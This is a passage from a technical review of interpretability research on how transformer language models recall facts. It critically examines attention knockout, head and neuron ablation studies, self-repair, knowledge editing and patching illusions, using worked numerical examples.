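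A blocked token gets a weight of zero in every head of the layer. The other weights grow, because they still have to add up to one. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the subject, 0.3 on the relation and 0.1 elsewhere, blocking the subject raises the last two to 0.75 and 0.25. Knockout therefore also strengthens whatever the head reads from the remaining tokens.

For each model, Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and in five at a time in GPT-J, which has 28. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. It did so whether the subject or the relation came first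 in the sentence. This is the main evidence that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

Geva and colleagues found evidence for subject enrichment, the first of their three stages, by projecting the vector at the subject's last token onto the vocabulary. They measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share, the attributes rate, climbed to nearly 50 per cent in the later layers. For the average of the subject's original token embeddings, it was 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J. They also set the outputs of either the MLPs or the attention layers at the subject's last token to zero, ten layers at a time, and concluded that the early MLPs are the main source of the added attributes.

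For the American footballer Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J include "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". The top tokens for Sukarno in GPT-2 include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". An enriched vector therefore seems to contain loose associations with the subject as well as facts about it. The attributes rate can't reliably separate the two, because any word in the paragraphs counts as an attribute.

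Knockout shows that the last position depends on information from the subject, but it doesn't show which information. The upper heads might extract "Paris" from the vector for France, as the third stage of this account requires, or they might extract only the name "France", and later layers would then produce "Paris".

### Heads that pass on the name

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue for something close to the second possibility. On their account, heads copy "France" to the last position, and an MLP there turns it into "Paris". They compare this to a program that passes a country's name to a function called get_capital.

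Most of their evidence comes from GPT-2 small and 225 prompts, which combine 15 countries with 15 wordings. They projected the vector at the last position onto the vocabulary after each layer. The country's name became prominent in layer 9. In layer 10, the capital was still behind the country after the attention heads had written their outputs, and moved ahead only after the MLP.

Patching showed that heads L9H8 and L10H0 did most to support the right answer. Both attend mainly to the country, and the more they attend to it, the further their outputs point towards the country's own name, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90.

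The MLP's part is harder to see. Its output in layer 10 is almost at right angles to the vocabulary vectors of both the country and the capital, so projecting it onto the vocabulary reveals neither. To study it, Lv and colleagues approximated each MLP's output $m$ by a weighted sum of the vector $r$ entering the layer and the outputs $a_h$ of the layer's heads, plus a constant vector $b$:

$$m \approx b + \sum_h w_h a_h + w_r r .$$

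In layer 10, the part of $b$ in the plane containing the country's and capital's vocabulary vectors points almost exactly from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. Adding it would move the prediction from "France" towards "Paris".

This evidence is weaker than it appears. The similarity measures the direction of $b$ within the plane but not how much of $b$ lies there, and for any one pair of words a random direction would align this closely about one time in ten. The similarities for GPT-2 medium and large were 0.661 and 0.821, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, Lv and colleagues placed the step in layer 27 of GPT-2 large partly because the alignment was best there, even though the capital first overtook the country in layer 22.

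The constant $b$ is also the same for every country, so it can't store a separate capital for each. It could work only if the direction from country to capital is similar for all pairs, so that one vector added to "France" gives "Paris" and added to "Japan" gives "Tokyo". Relations without this pattern would need something else. For products and their developers, such as the iPhone and Apple, the similarity in GPT-2 small was 0.635.

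Lv and colleagues used a similar fit to argue that the MLP in layer 9 amplifies what L9H8 writes. The weight for that head is the largest in the layer, but it is only 0.08, so the MLP would add 8 per cent to the head's output.

The heads also do more than deliver a name. Given a country's vector, L9H8's OV circuit ranks some correct capitals among its top five tokens, and it produces some capitals even from the country's original embedding. Lv and colleagues call this a partial application of the function. In the same model, L10H7 and L11H10 lower the score of the country's name, as expected of copy-suppression heads, so heads also cause some of the shift away from "France".

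GPT-2 small is also an awkward model for this study. Its average final probability for the right capital was only about 5.5 per cent, and it often gave "not" a higher probability. Geva and colleagues used much larger models and only prompts that the models answered correctly. Lv and colleagues say their account generally holds in models up to Llama-2 7B, but the detailed measurements above come from the GPT-2 family.

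### Telling extraction from passing on

Both accounts predict that blocking attention to "France" will harm the answer, because both require the heads to read the country. The accounts differ on what the heads write. If a head extracts the capital, its own output should favour "Paris" over "France" before any later MLP acts on it. Several subject heads in Pythia-2.8b are extractors by this measure. From the enriched vector for Roger Federer, they write "tennis" rather than "Federer".

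A stronger test would change the country that the heads read while holding the later MLPs at the last position to their original outputs. The answer should switch to the new country's capital if the heads extract capitals, but not if the MLPs supply them.

Niwa and colleagues ran this kind of test with years instead of countries. Their prompts concern facts that change over time, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" (Real Madrid) and the same sentence with 2020 (Juventus). They took the information that the last position receives directly from "2010", inserted it into the 2020 run, and measured how far this moved the model's preference between the two answers towards its value in the 2010 run.

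When the MLPs at the last position could respond to the inserted information, their response accounted for 37 to 49 per cent of the gap between the two runs, depending on the model. When they were held at their outputs from the 2020 run, the inserted information closed at most 1 per cent of the gap. On this path, attention supplies the year and the MLPs turn it into a preference for a club, much as Lv and colleagues describe for countries and capitals.

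The year also affects the answer through the subject. Because "2010" comes before "Ronaldo", it can change the vector at the subject's last token. Niwa and colleagues copied that vector from the 2010 run into the 2020 run. This raised the score of the 2010 answer, lowered that of the 2020 answer and left the scores of other years' answers largely unchanged. A general "2010" component, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. The enriched vector therefore seems to contain the club for that particular player and year.

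Even this route depends partly on later MLPs. When Niwa and colleagues replaced the subject's vectors with versions with no information about the year, the MLPs at the last position mediated 17 to 30 per cent of the gap between the runs. The heads may extract something close to the answer, which the MLPs then refine, and in that case both accounts would be partly right.

The balance between the two routes also differs between relations. When only one route at a time could use the year, the two separate gains added up to nearly the same gain as both routes together. The subject route supplied 64 to 75 per cent of the combined effect for questions about the position someone held, but only 20 to 46 per cent for questions about someone's sports team. An experiment on a single relation, such as countries and capitals, is therefore a poor basis for generalising about how a model recalls facts.

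### Removing only what heads read from the subject

The same study tested whether the relation affects which heads read the subject. It used four models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and a DeepSeek model built on Llama. Each prompt began with five completed examples about other subjects, relations and years.

Niwa and colleagues changed either the relation, for instance from "played for" to "was attending", or the year. They then compared how the heads in each layer divided up the attention that the last position paid to the subject's last token. If $\pi_h$ is head $h$'s share of the layer's attention to that token before the change and $\pi'_h$ is its share afterwards, the size of the change is

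$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_h |\pi_h - \pi'_h| .$$

If a layer has two heads and their shares shift from 80 and 20 per cent to 30 and 70 per cent, then $D = 0.5$. In every layer of all four models, changing the relation produced a larger $D$ than changing the year.

A head's attention can change without affecting the answer, so the researchers then ran an ablation. They scored each head by how much more its attention to the subject changed with the relation than with the year, and selected the top 10 per cent, which is about 100 of 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B.

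Testing heads on the same prompts used to choose them can exaggerate their importance, since some will have been chosen because of quirks in those prompts. Niwa and colleagues avoided this by cross-fitting. They divided the subject–relation pairs into five groups, chose heads using four groups and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had served as the test. All prompts about one pair stayed in the same group, so no test prompt was a selection prompt with only the year changed. However, the same relation could appear in both the selection and test groups, so the test doesn't show that the chosen heads would matter for a new relation.

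For each chosen head, they subtracted only what it read from the subject's last token $s$ and wrote at the last position $N$:

$$A_{Ns}\, W_O W_V\, x_s .$$

Niwa and colleagues don't explain why they left the rest of the head's output in place, but subtracting only one source makes the test more precise. The same head may also attend to the relation, the year or the examples, and removing the whole head would disrupt all of this at once. Subtracting one source also leaves the head's other attention weights unchanged, whereas attention knockout changes them.

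Removing these contributions changed the model's top answer on about 63 per cent of previously correct prompts in Llama, 52 per cent in both Qwen and Ministral, and 67 per cent in the DeepSeek model. Removing contributions of similar size from randomly chosen heads in the same layers changed the top answer on 8 to 12 per cent. For heads whose attention responded more to the year than to the relation, the figure was 2 to 5 per cent.

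These large differences leave little doubt that the models rely on what the selected heads read from the subject. They are weaker evidence that the heads are important because of their sensitivity to the relation. The selection used raw attention weights, so it favoured heads that attend strongly to the subject for at least some relations. The random heads were meant to control for this, but they had to come from the unselected heads in the same layer. In a layer where up to half of the heads had been selected, the closest available match may still have contributed much less. The time-sensitive heads are a weaker comparison because they were matched only for their number in each layer. The experiment also removed about a tenth of the model's heads at once, so it doesn't show that any particular head is necessary.

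### Why the results differ from those in Pythia-2.8b

In Pythia-2.8b, by contrast, Chughtai and colleagues had found only a few subject heads, such as L17H2, whose attention changes with the relation.

Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. The handful included only heads whose attention changed in ways that made sense. Chughtai and colleagues also saw subject heads whose attention varied between relations in ways they mostly could not interpret, and the measure $D$ counts both kinds of change. Chughtai and colleagues analysed several heads on prompts about one person, Michael Jordan, while Niwa and colleagues measured every head on many subjects.

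The wording of the prompts may also matter. A head's query at the last position depends partly on the word there. Most of the Pythia prompts end in "of" whatever the relation, so that word could not cause differences in attention between them. Replacing "played for" with "was attending" changes both the relation and the last word, and the new word might redirect attention by itself. Some replacements in the later study keep the last word, such as "held the position of" and "was the chair of". Comparing these with the replacements that change it would show how much of the effect is due to the relation.

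The newer models are also two to three times as large, and the five examples may have clarified what kind of answer each prompt required. Nobody has separated these influences, but applying $D$ and the same ablation to Pythia-2.8b would be a good start. For now, the 2026 result is the better guide to current models of this size, because it covers four of them and includes a causal test.

Both results can also hold for the same head. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on "Jordan" when the question is about his sport and 0.3 when it is about his country. The relation clearly affects the head, but the head still promotes "basketball" at half the strength when the question is about his country. Evidence that attention depends on the relation therefore doesn't show that subject heads stop promoting attributes the question doesn't ask about.

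### Self-repair

When researchers remove a head, later components may partly compensate for it. This is called self-repair, or the hydra effect, after a 2023 paper by Tom McGrath and others. Chughtai and colleagues cite it as a known problem for ablations in factual recall.

Suppose head X adds 3 to the logit of "Italy" and a later head, Y, adds 1. If X is missing, Y adds 3 instead of 1.

| Heads removed | X adds | Y adds | Total | Fall in the logit |
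|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 4 | – |
| X | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Ablating the heads one at a time makes them look equally important, and their separate effects add up to 2, half of the true combined effect. Direct logit attribution correctly shows that X adds 3 in a normal run, but it does not show that the model can nearly do without X.

A model can partly compensate for a removed head without dedicated backup heads. Removing a head that predicts "Mary" in the sentence about John and Mary should leave the copy-suppression head L10H7 with less to suppress, so the logit for "Mary" would fall by less than the removed head had contributed. A smaller divisor in the final LayerNorm can have a similar effect.

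Because of self-repair, Chughtai and colleagues removed only direct contributions to the logits. This leaves out any effect a component has through later layers. The omission would be serious for a head that passes on a country's name for an MLP to use, since the head's direct effect on the capital's logit could be close to zero.

Removing many heads together limits the problem differently. Niwa and colleagues recalculated each selected head's contribution during the modified run before subtracting it, so if a later selected head had read more from the subject in response, the subtraction would have removed that extra contribution too. The unselected heads and the MLPs could still compensate, so the flip rates may understate how much the model normally depends on the selected heads. Attention knockout has a related limitation, because layers outside the blocked window can still read the subject.

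Compensation doesn't always occur. When Niwa and colleagues weakened the route through the subject, the direct route from the year did not get stronger. The estimated changes, as a fraction of the gap between the two runs, ranged from −0.045 to 0.010, and none differed clearly from zero.

Restoring an activation and removing it also test different things. If either of two components is enough for the right answer, restoring one makes it look important, but removing one doesn't. If the model needs both, the reverse is true.

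| What the model needs | Corrupted run with only A restored | Normal run with only A removed |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | Right answer returns | Right answer remains |
| Both A and B | Answer stays wrong | Answer becomes wrong |

The low figure for attention at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL therefore means that restoring attention there does little by itself, but the model may still need that attention to recall facts.

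### Other model families, diffusion models and speech

The early site appears to differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token. Part of the evidence comes from a knockout that blocks each module's output. Meng and colleagues froze the outputs instead, which, according to the paper, does not sufficiently suppress the influence of attention.

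Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also found an early contribution from attention in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the MLPs were still the main part of the early site. In both studies, early attention mattered more in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, but the results differ on whether it mattered most. Restoration and blocking can rank components differently, so this difference may come partly from the methods.

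Park and Jo mainly studied masked diffusion models, which start from a row of masked positions and fill in a few at a time. Each position can attend to the text on both sides. In an ordinary transformer, the last token of a name is the only one of its tokens that can draw on the whole name, which is a natural reason for the model to collect facts there. Diffusion models don't have this constraint, but causal tracing found the same two sites in LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B: MLPs at the subject's last token in the early to middle layers, and attention at the answer position in the upper layers.

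The early peaks were weaker and more spread out than in comparable ordinary models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence. LLaDA provides better evidence than Dream that the site does not depend on left-to-right training, because its developers trained it from scratch. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have inherited the site.

The usual explanation of misfiring needs more care in these models, because even a question that comes after the subject can change the subject's vector. The vector for "Jordan" might already favour a country or a sport, depending on the question. The location of the two sites doesn't show whether this happens.

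Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, traced recall in SpiritLM, a model built on Llama 2 that accepts both written text and spoken audio converted into tokens. Written prompts gave nearly the same results as in Llama 2, but when the prompts were spoken, restoring activations had much smaller and more diffuse effects. Some effect remained around the subject in both the MLPs and attention.

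The weaker effects with spoken prompts may come from the experimental setup rather than a difference in how the model recalls facts. The prompts used a synthetic voice, and an automatic transcription of them had a word error rate of 19 per cent. The researchers also had to estimate which audio tokens belonged to the subject. If a spoken name covers many short audio tokens, each may hold only a little of the information held by the last token of the written name, so restoring one would recover less. Modica and colleagues say they cannot tell whether such problems or a real gap between the model's handling of text and speech explains the result. Because they traced whole attention layers, their results also don't show whether the same heads take information from the subject in both cases. Removing those heads' subject contributions on matched written and spoken prompts could test this.

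## Testing whether a component is specific to a subject or relation

A component is specific to a relation only if intervening on it changes the model's answers about that relation but not its answers about other relations or its predictions on unrelated text. The same test applies to subjects. Removing a "Michael Jordan head" should make the model worse at naming his sport, league and country without affecting its answers about Roger Federer.

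Let $\Delta_T$ be the average fall in the right answer's logit on the target facts, and $\Delta_k$ the average fall on the $k$-th other kind of text. The component is specific if $\Delta_T$ is large and every $|\Delta_k|$ is close to zero. Averaging the $\Delta_k$ instead can hide a large effect on one kind of text. If removing a head lowers the logit by 1.5 on one kind and has no effect on nine others, the average is only 0.15. The absolute value is needed because a component also affects unrelated predictions if intervening on it improves them.

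### A constructed example

The figures in this table are invented. They show how far the correct answer's logit falls when a researcher removes a whole head and when they remove only what the head reads from the subject's tokens.

| Kind of text | Whole head removed | Only the subject-token contribution removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sports facts | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Country facts | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Code | 1.5 | 0 |

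Removing the whole head lowers the right answer's logit by 2.0 on sports facts, 0.2 on country facts and 1.5 on code. If the other logits stay the same, the right answer's odds become about 7, 1.2 and 4.5 times worse, respectively. The head matters far more for sports than for countries, but its effect on code shows that the head as a whole is not specific to sport. Someone who tested only facts would miss that effect and call it a sport head.

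The last column supports the narrower claim that the information the head reads from the subject is important for sports facts but hardly matters for country facts. The head may therefore contain a pathway specific to sport, alongside another used for code. Niwa and colleagues removed this kind of contribution in their study of facts that change over time.

The zero for code is weaker evidence than it looks, because a code prompt may have no subject in the sense used for facts. There would then be nothing to remove, and the fall would be zero by definition. Code can contain people's names, for example in comments, so a fairer test would remove whatever the head reads from any personal name in any text.

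A label based on one task can misdescribe a head. In GPT-2 small, for example, L10H0 helps to name capitals by attending to the country and passing on its name. But Lv and colleagues note that it is active across a variety of tasks, including some that depend only on information in the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* lists the same head among those that most strongly favour a false answer stated earlier in the prompt. If the head passes on whatever it attends to, that would explain both results, and the label "capital head" would not describe what it does.

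### Scaling a head on questions about capitals

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) looked for heads that determine whether a model answers with a fact learned in training or with a false statement from the prompt. A typical prompt contains the statement that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about what the capital of Poland is. They made 62,992 prompts by combining 248 countries with the capitals of other countries.

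In Pythia-1.4b, they used direct logit attribution on 200 of these prompts to find heads that consistently favoured the true capital or the false one. They then scaled the candidates up and down and kept the head with the strongest effect in each direction. The head that favoured true capitals was L15H7, which they call the memory head. Multiplying its value vectors by −0.7 raised the share of false capitals across all the prompts from 26 to 86 per cent and lowered the share of true ones from 43 to 4 per cent.

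A negative multiplier makes the head oppose whatever it would normally support, rather than just removing the head's contribution. So the result shows that the head can control the answer, but it overstates how much the model depends on the head. Turning the head up had a much smaller effect, raising the share of true capitals only to 50 per cent.

Yu and colleagues then applied the same scaling to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of fact. They were testing whether the method generalises, but the result is also evidence about specificity. The shares of true and false answers both fell, and the model gave more answers that were neither, so the intervention affected other prompts too. But because CounterFact includes questions about places, we can't tell without a breakdown by relation whether the damage extended beyond geography.

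Another doubt is that reversing the head may have made the model more likely to copy the whole earlier sentence, with the false capital as a by-product. Before the intervention, the model often produced sentences such as "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda", and 7,961 answers began with "The capital of", followed by the country and "is". Afterwards, 57,440 answers began that way, and 92 per cent of those gave the false capital. Yu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation but ask for more experiments.

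Yu and colleagues also examined the head's weights by singular value decomposition. Many of the head's output directions promote words for places and nationalities, such as "Italian", "Naples" and "Athens". Others promote short strings of letters such as "WM" and "KL", which have no obvious connection with capitals. The researchers caution in a footnote that promoting memorised capitals may not be the head's only function. In another sample of prompts, they found that scaling a different head, L11H11, gave similar results, although its weights were harder to interpret.

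### The effect of two heads on different kinds of facts

The copy-suppression heads L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 small have also appeared to control factual recall. *Competition of Mechanisms* strengthened their attention to a false answer by multiplying two of the model's 33,264 attention values on a prompt by five, and the model then gave the true answer far more often.

An intervention that controls recall in general should work on facts of every kind. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* sorted the prompts into 26 subject areas, and more than half came from two of them, vehicles and computers. After the same intervention, true answers outnumbered false ones only in those two areas and in telecommunications. Prompts about vehicles and computers are mostly about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually begins with the company's, as in "Honda Aviator".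 This fits Campregher and colleagues' evidence that much of the apparent recall was copying from the subject.

The prompt's wording also mattered. With the heads' attention multiplied by five, 50 per cent of the true or false answers were true when the prompt began with "Validate", but only 31 per cent were when it began with "Review".

Rephrasing the second sentence as a question raised the share of true answers after the intervention from 50 to 64 per cent. The share is 94 per cent only if one leaves out prompts where the model gave neither the true answer nor the stated falsehood. Of the 4,329 prompts, the model gave the true answer on 2,751, the falsehood on 175 and something else on 1,403, or about a third. One would expect these other answers if the heads suppress copying without supplying the fact.

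The method worked less well on Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off the head that contributed most to the false answer had little effect, as did strengthening the two that contributed most to the true one. The best result was a rise in true answers from 15 to 22 per cent. The newer model may spread this function over more heads, or logit attribution may not identify the heads that matter.

### Heads for time-specific facts

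In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tried to check more directly for effects elsewhere. They looked for heads that help a model recall facts tied to a year, such as who was president of South Korea in 2004. For each of a range of these facts, they found a small circuit of heads, MLPs and connections that could largely reproduce the model's answer. They did the same for facts that do not depend on the year, such as the number of sides of a triangle. They selected as candidates the heads that appeared in nearly all the time-specific circuits and in none of the others, and called them temporal heads.

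They then set the outputs of these heads to zero. The scores for time-specific and time-independent facts are average probabilities in per cent. The last column gives F1 scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one.

| Model | Heads removed | Time-specific facts | Time-independent facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
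| Llama-2-7B-chat | L15H0, L18H3 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-chat | L17H15 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | L10H13 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

In all three models, the heads mattered more for the time-specific facts than for anything else in the table. This is stronger evidence of specificity than there is for the capital head. But the effects are modest. The time-specific score fell by about 14 per cent of its original value in Llama, 12 per cent in Qwen and 27 per cent in Phi-3, so the models clearly have other ways to use the year.

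Park and colleagues chose heads that were absent from the circuits for time-independent facts, so the result of the comparison with those facts also depends partly on how the heads were chosen. They did not use TriviaQA to choose the heads, which makes it the more independent check. But TriviaQA, like the rest of the table, consists of questions about facts, so it does not show what the heads do in code or a story. The table also does not include randomly chosen heads, which would show how much of the fall comes from removing any head from those layers.

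Two results favour the view that these heads respond to time rather than to numbers in general, because the two descriptions predict different outcomes in each case. Park and colleagues included facts about Roman numerals and geometric shapes among the time-independent ones, and the heads did not appear in those circuits. The heads did appear, with a weaker effect, when the prompt replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens".

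Some heads appeared only in time-specific circuits, but none appeared only in time-independent ones. Park and colleagues suggest that models reuse much of the machinery for ordinary facts to recall facts with a date. If so, there may be fewer heads specific to one ordinary relation.

### Neurons for particular relations

An MLP neuron is a much smaller unit than a head, so neurons might separate relations more cleanly. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 2 7B and 13B with 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive and a person's father.

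For each relation, one study measured how well each neuron's average output over a prompt separated prompts about that relation from prompts about others. It then set the outputs of the 3,000 best neurons, out of about 836,000 in the smaller model, to zero and asked the model about 50 subjects per relation that had not been used in the search. Accuracy fell for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The neurons therefore do more than store the facts used to find them.

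The neurons might still respond to the wording of the prompts, since the new prompts used the same templates. Liu and colleagues translated the test prompts into five languages and found that removing the same neurons usually lowered accuracy in those languages too. A neuron that only detected an English word would be unlikely to have this effect.

Some relations share many neurons. The sets for a person's mother and father have 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in common, although the prompts for these two relations also share many subjects. The sets for a person's occupation and an athlete's playing position share 297. Two random sets of 3,000 neurons from the whole model would share only about 11, but about 90% of the neurons in each of these two sets are still unshared.

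Overlap was a poor predictor of the effects of removing the neurons. The table lists some of the effects on other relations.

| Neurons removed | Relation affected | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An athlete's sport | An athlete's position | Worse | Worse |
| A star's constellation | A landmark's continent | Worse | Worse |
| A company's chief executive | A company's headquarters | Slightly better | Slightly better |
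| A landmark's country | A landmark's continent | Better | Worse |

Removing the neurons for sport harmed answers about playing position, but removing those for position did not harm answers about sport. This may be because a model needs to identify the sport before it can name a position. In the 7B model, removing the neurons for any of five other relations made answers about people's mothers more accurate. Such improvements show that some neurons that help with one relation interfere with another.

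The number of neurons removed also affects how specific they seem. On average, accuracy on the other relations stayed fairly stable until Liu and colleagues removed between 3,000 and 10,000 neurons. But when they removed 50,000 neurons for company headquarters, accuracy on every relation approached zero, perhaps because the set then included neurons the model needs to generate any answer. For constellations, removing 50 neurons cut accuracy from 80 to 50 per cent. For occupations, accuracy was still about 20 per cent after they removed 50,000.

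A model may also still recall a fact after removing either part of a set of neurons, and fail only after removing the whole set. Across the 12 relations, the 7B model answered 103 prompts correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but failed on them without the top 3,000. With only the other 2,000 removed, it failed on 25 of the 103. A search for the few neurons responsible for one fact would therefore often find none that are necessary for recalling it.

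Liu and colleagues conclude that relation-specific neurons exist. Their evidence supports the claim that some groups of neurons matter more for one relation than for others, but it does not show that any individual neuron serves only one relation. Some of the neurons may also represent a topic, since in the 13B model the neurons for chief executives overlap with those that respond to companies in general. The tests cover only other factual relations, so, like the facts-only test in the constructed example, they do not show whether the neurons are also used for tasks other than factual recall.

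### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where a model stores a fact, since that would seem the natural place to change it. Their results motivated an editing method called ROME. It adds the product of a column vector and a row vector to an MLP weight matrix, much like adding one key-value pair to an associative memory.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to replace each right answer with a wrong one, trying several layers for each fact. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved:

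$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. If an edit raises it from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is 0.75.

Tracing results barely predicted how well an edit worked, although edits should have worked better in layers where tracing found more of the fact. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. Across all layers, the edited layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the edit score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

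Part of the reason is that ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at the other layers tested, except the last. Scores varied too little among the successful layers for tracing to explain much, and the 94.7 per cent probably reflects mainly the difference between the last layer and the rest. This does not make the assumption more plausible, because edits still succeed at layers where tracing finds little of the fact.

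Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results were most closely related to editing success when the editing task was made to resemble tracing, by adding noise to the subject and training the model to give the right answer anyway. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

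These experiments also include a test of specificity. After an edit to a fact about Paris, the model should still answer correctly about a similar subject, such as Marseille. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the new answer for the similar subject before and after the edit, then

$$\text{neighbourhood score} = 1 - \frac{|p' - p|}{0.5 + |p - 0.5|}.$$

The denominator is the largest change possible from $p$. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the change is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so the score is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Tracing did not predict this score usefully either. The measure covers only similar subjects with the same relation, so an edit could score perfectly and still damage the model's handling of code or its recall of other facts about Paris.

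Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. They still regard tracing as informative about where representations carry a fact during a run. Tracing also helped to identify the subject's last token as a good position to edit, but it did not identify the best layer.

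Later results are mixed on whether better localisation helps, but Park and colleagues found a case where it seems to. They recorded a head's output on prompts where the model got the year right and added it to the same head's output on prompts where the model got the year wrong. In one example, this changed the model's answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was president at the time. They tried this with every head in Llama 2, and L18H3, which they had already identified as a temporal head, corrected the most answers. This supports using circuits to choose where to intervene, at least for facts that depend on the year.

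Unlike Hase and colleagues' experiment, this one changes activations during a run instead of weights, studies heads instead of MLP layers, and uses a different localisation method. It also takes the correction from prompts that already contain the right answer in some form, so the head only has to pass it on. The weak results of head scaling in Llama-3.1-8B suggest the opposite, although the researchers could not tell whether they had located the right heads in that model.

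Localisation should be most useful when only one part of the model can hold the fact, as in the specially built transformers in *MLPs are Hebbians*. In an ordinary language model, researchers have to test an edit by its effects on the target facts and on everything else.

### When a pattern holds in only one dataset

Since whole heads are often too coarse, researchers may turn to smaller units, such as neurons, learned features or single directions, but these can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) chose neurons in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and read the sentences that activated them most strongly. A neuron could show a clear and consistent pattern that turned out to be illusory.

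Suppose, for example, that a neuron responds to the names of both athletes and chemicals. The examples that activate it most strongly would all mention athletes in a collection of sports news and chemicals in a collection of chemistry abstracts, so either collection alone would make the neuron look monosemantic. Reading more examples from the same collection would strengthen this false impression.

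Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to common text datasets, which cover only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. They recommend repeating such experiments on several datasets. The same advice applies to heads studied only on CounterFact, and to a learned feature that seems to mean "is in Italy" on that dataset.

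### When patching creates a new route

Causal tests on small units can produce false positives. Suppose a researcher looks for a single direction in an activation that represents the subject's country, copies only the part of the activation along that direction from one run to another, and sees the answer change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can happen even when the model does not normally use that direction to represent the country. The patch can activate a dormant pathway, which is one that could affect the answer but does not in normal runs.

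A small constructed example makes this clearer. Suppose an activation has two coordinates:

- The first is 1 when the subject is in Italy and −1 when it is in France, but no later layer reads it.
- The second is always 0, but if it were 1, later layers would raise the score of "Italy".

The model actually tells the two countries apart somewhere else. The activation is $x_I = (1, 0)$ for Italy and $x_F = (-1, 0)$ for France. Now take the direction halfway between the two coordinates, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and patch the Italian value along it into the French run:

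$$x' = x_F + \big(v \cdot (x_I - x_F)\big)\,v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1).$$

The patch has changed the second coordinate from 0 to 1, so the model now favours "Italy", although this coordinate never varies in normal runs. The first coordinate does vary with the country, but it has no effect on the answer. The direction appears to represent the country and control the answer only because it combines the two coordinates.

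Simple checks expose the problem in this example. Patching either coordinate alone doesn't change the answer, because later layers don't use the first and the second is 0 in both runs. Patching the whole activation doesn't change it either, because the result is $(1, 0)$ and later layers still read 0 from the second coordinate. If patching a small part of an activation has a large effect but patching the whole has none, the model probably doesn't use that part to do the task.

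Dormant pathways could also help explain why edits work in places where tracing doesn't find the fact. An edit that raises the probability of a new answer may create a new route to it and leave the original route intact. The edit's success would then be poor evidence of where the model stored the old fact.

Makelov and colleagues allow patching small parts of activations but ask for additional evidence that the chosen part reflects what the model does. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so the test may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

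The objection to the definition is strong, because a real direction will often combine a part that later layers use with a part they don't use. Whether such a direction is misleading depends on how much the part they use changes with the country in normal runs. In the constructed example that part never changes, but if it moved from 0 to 0.9 between France and Italy, the patch would mostly reproduce a change the model makes anyway.

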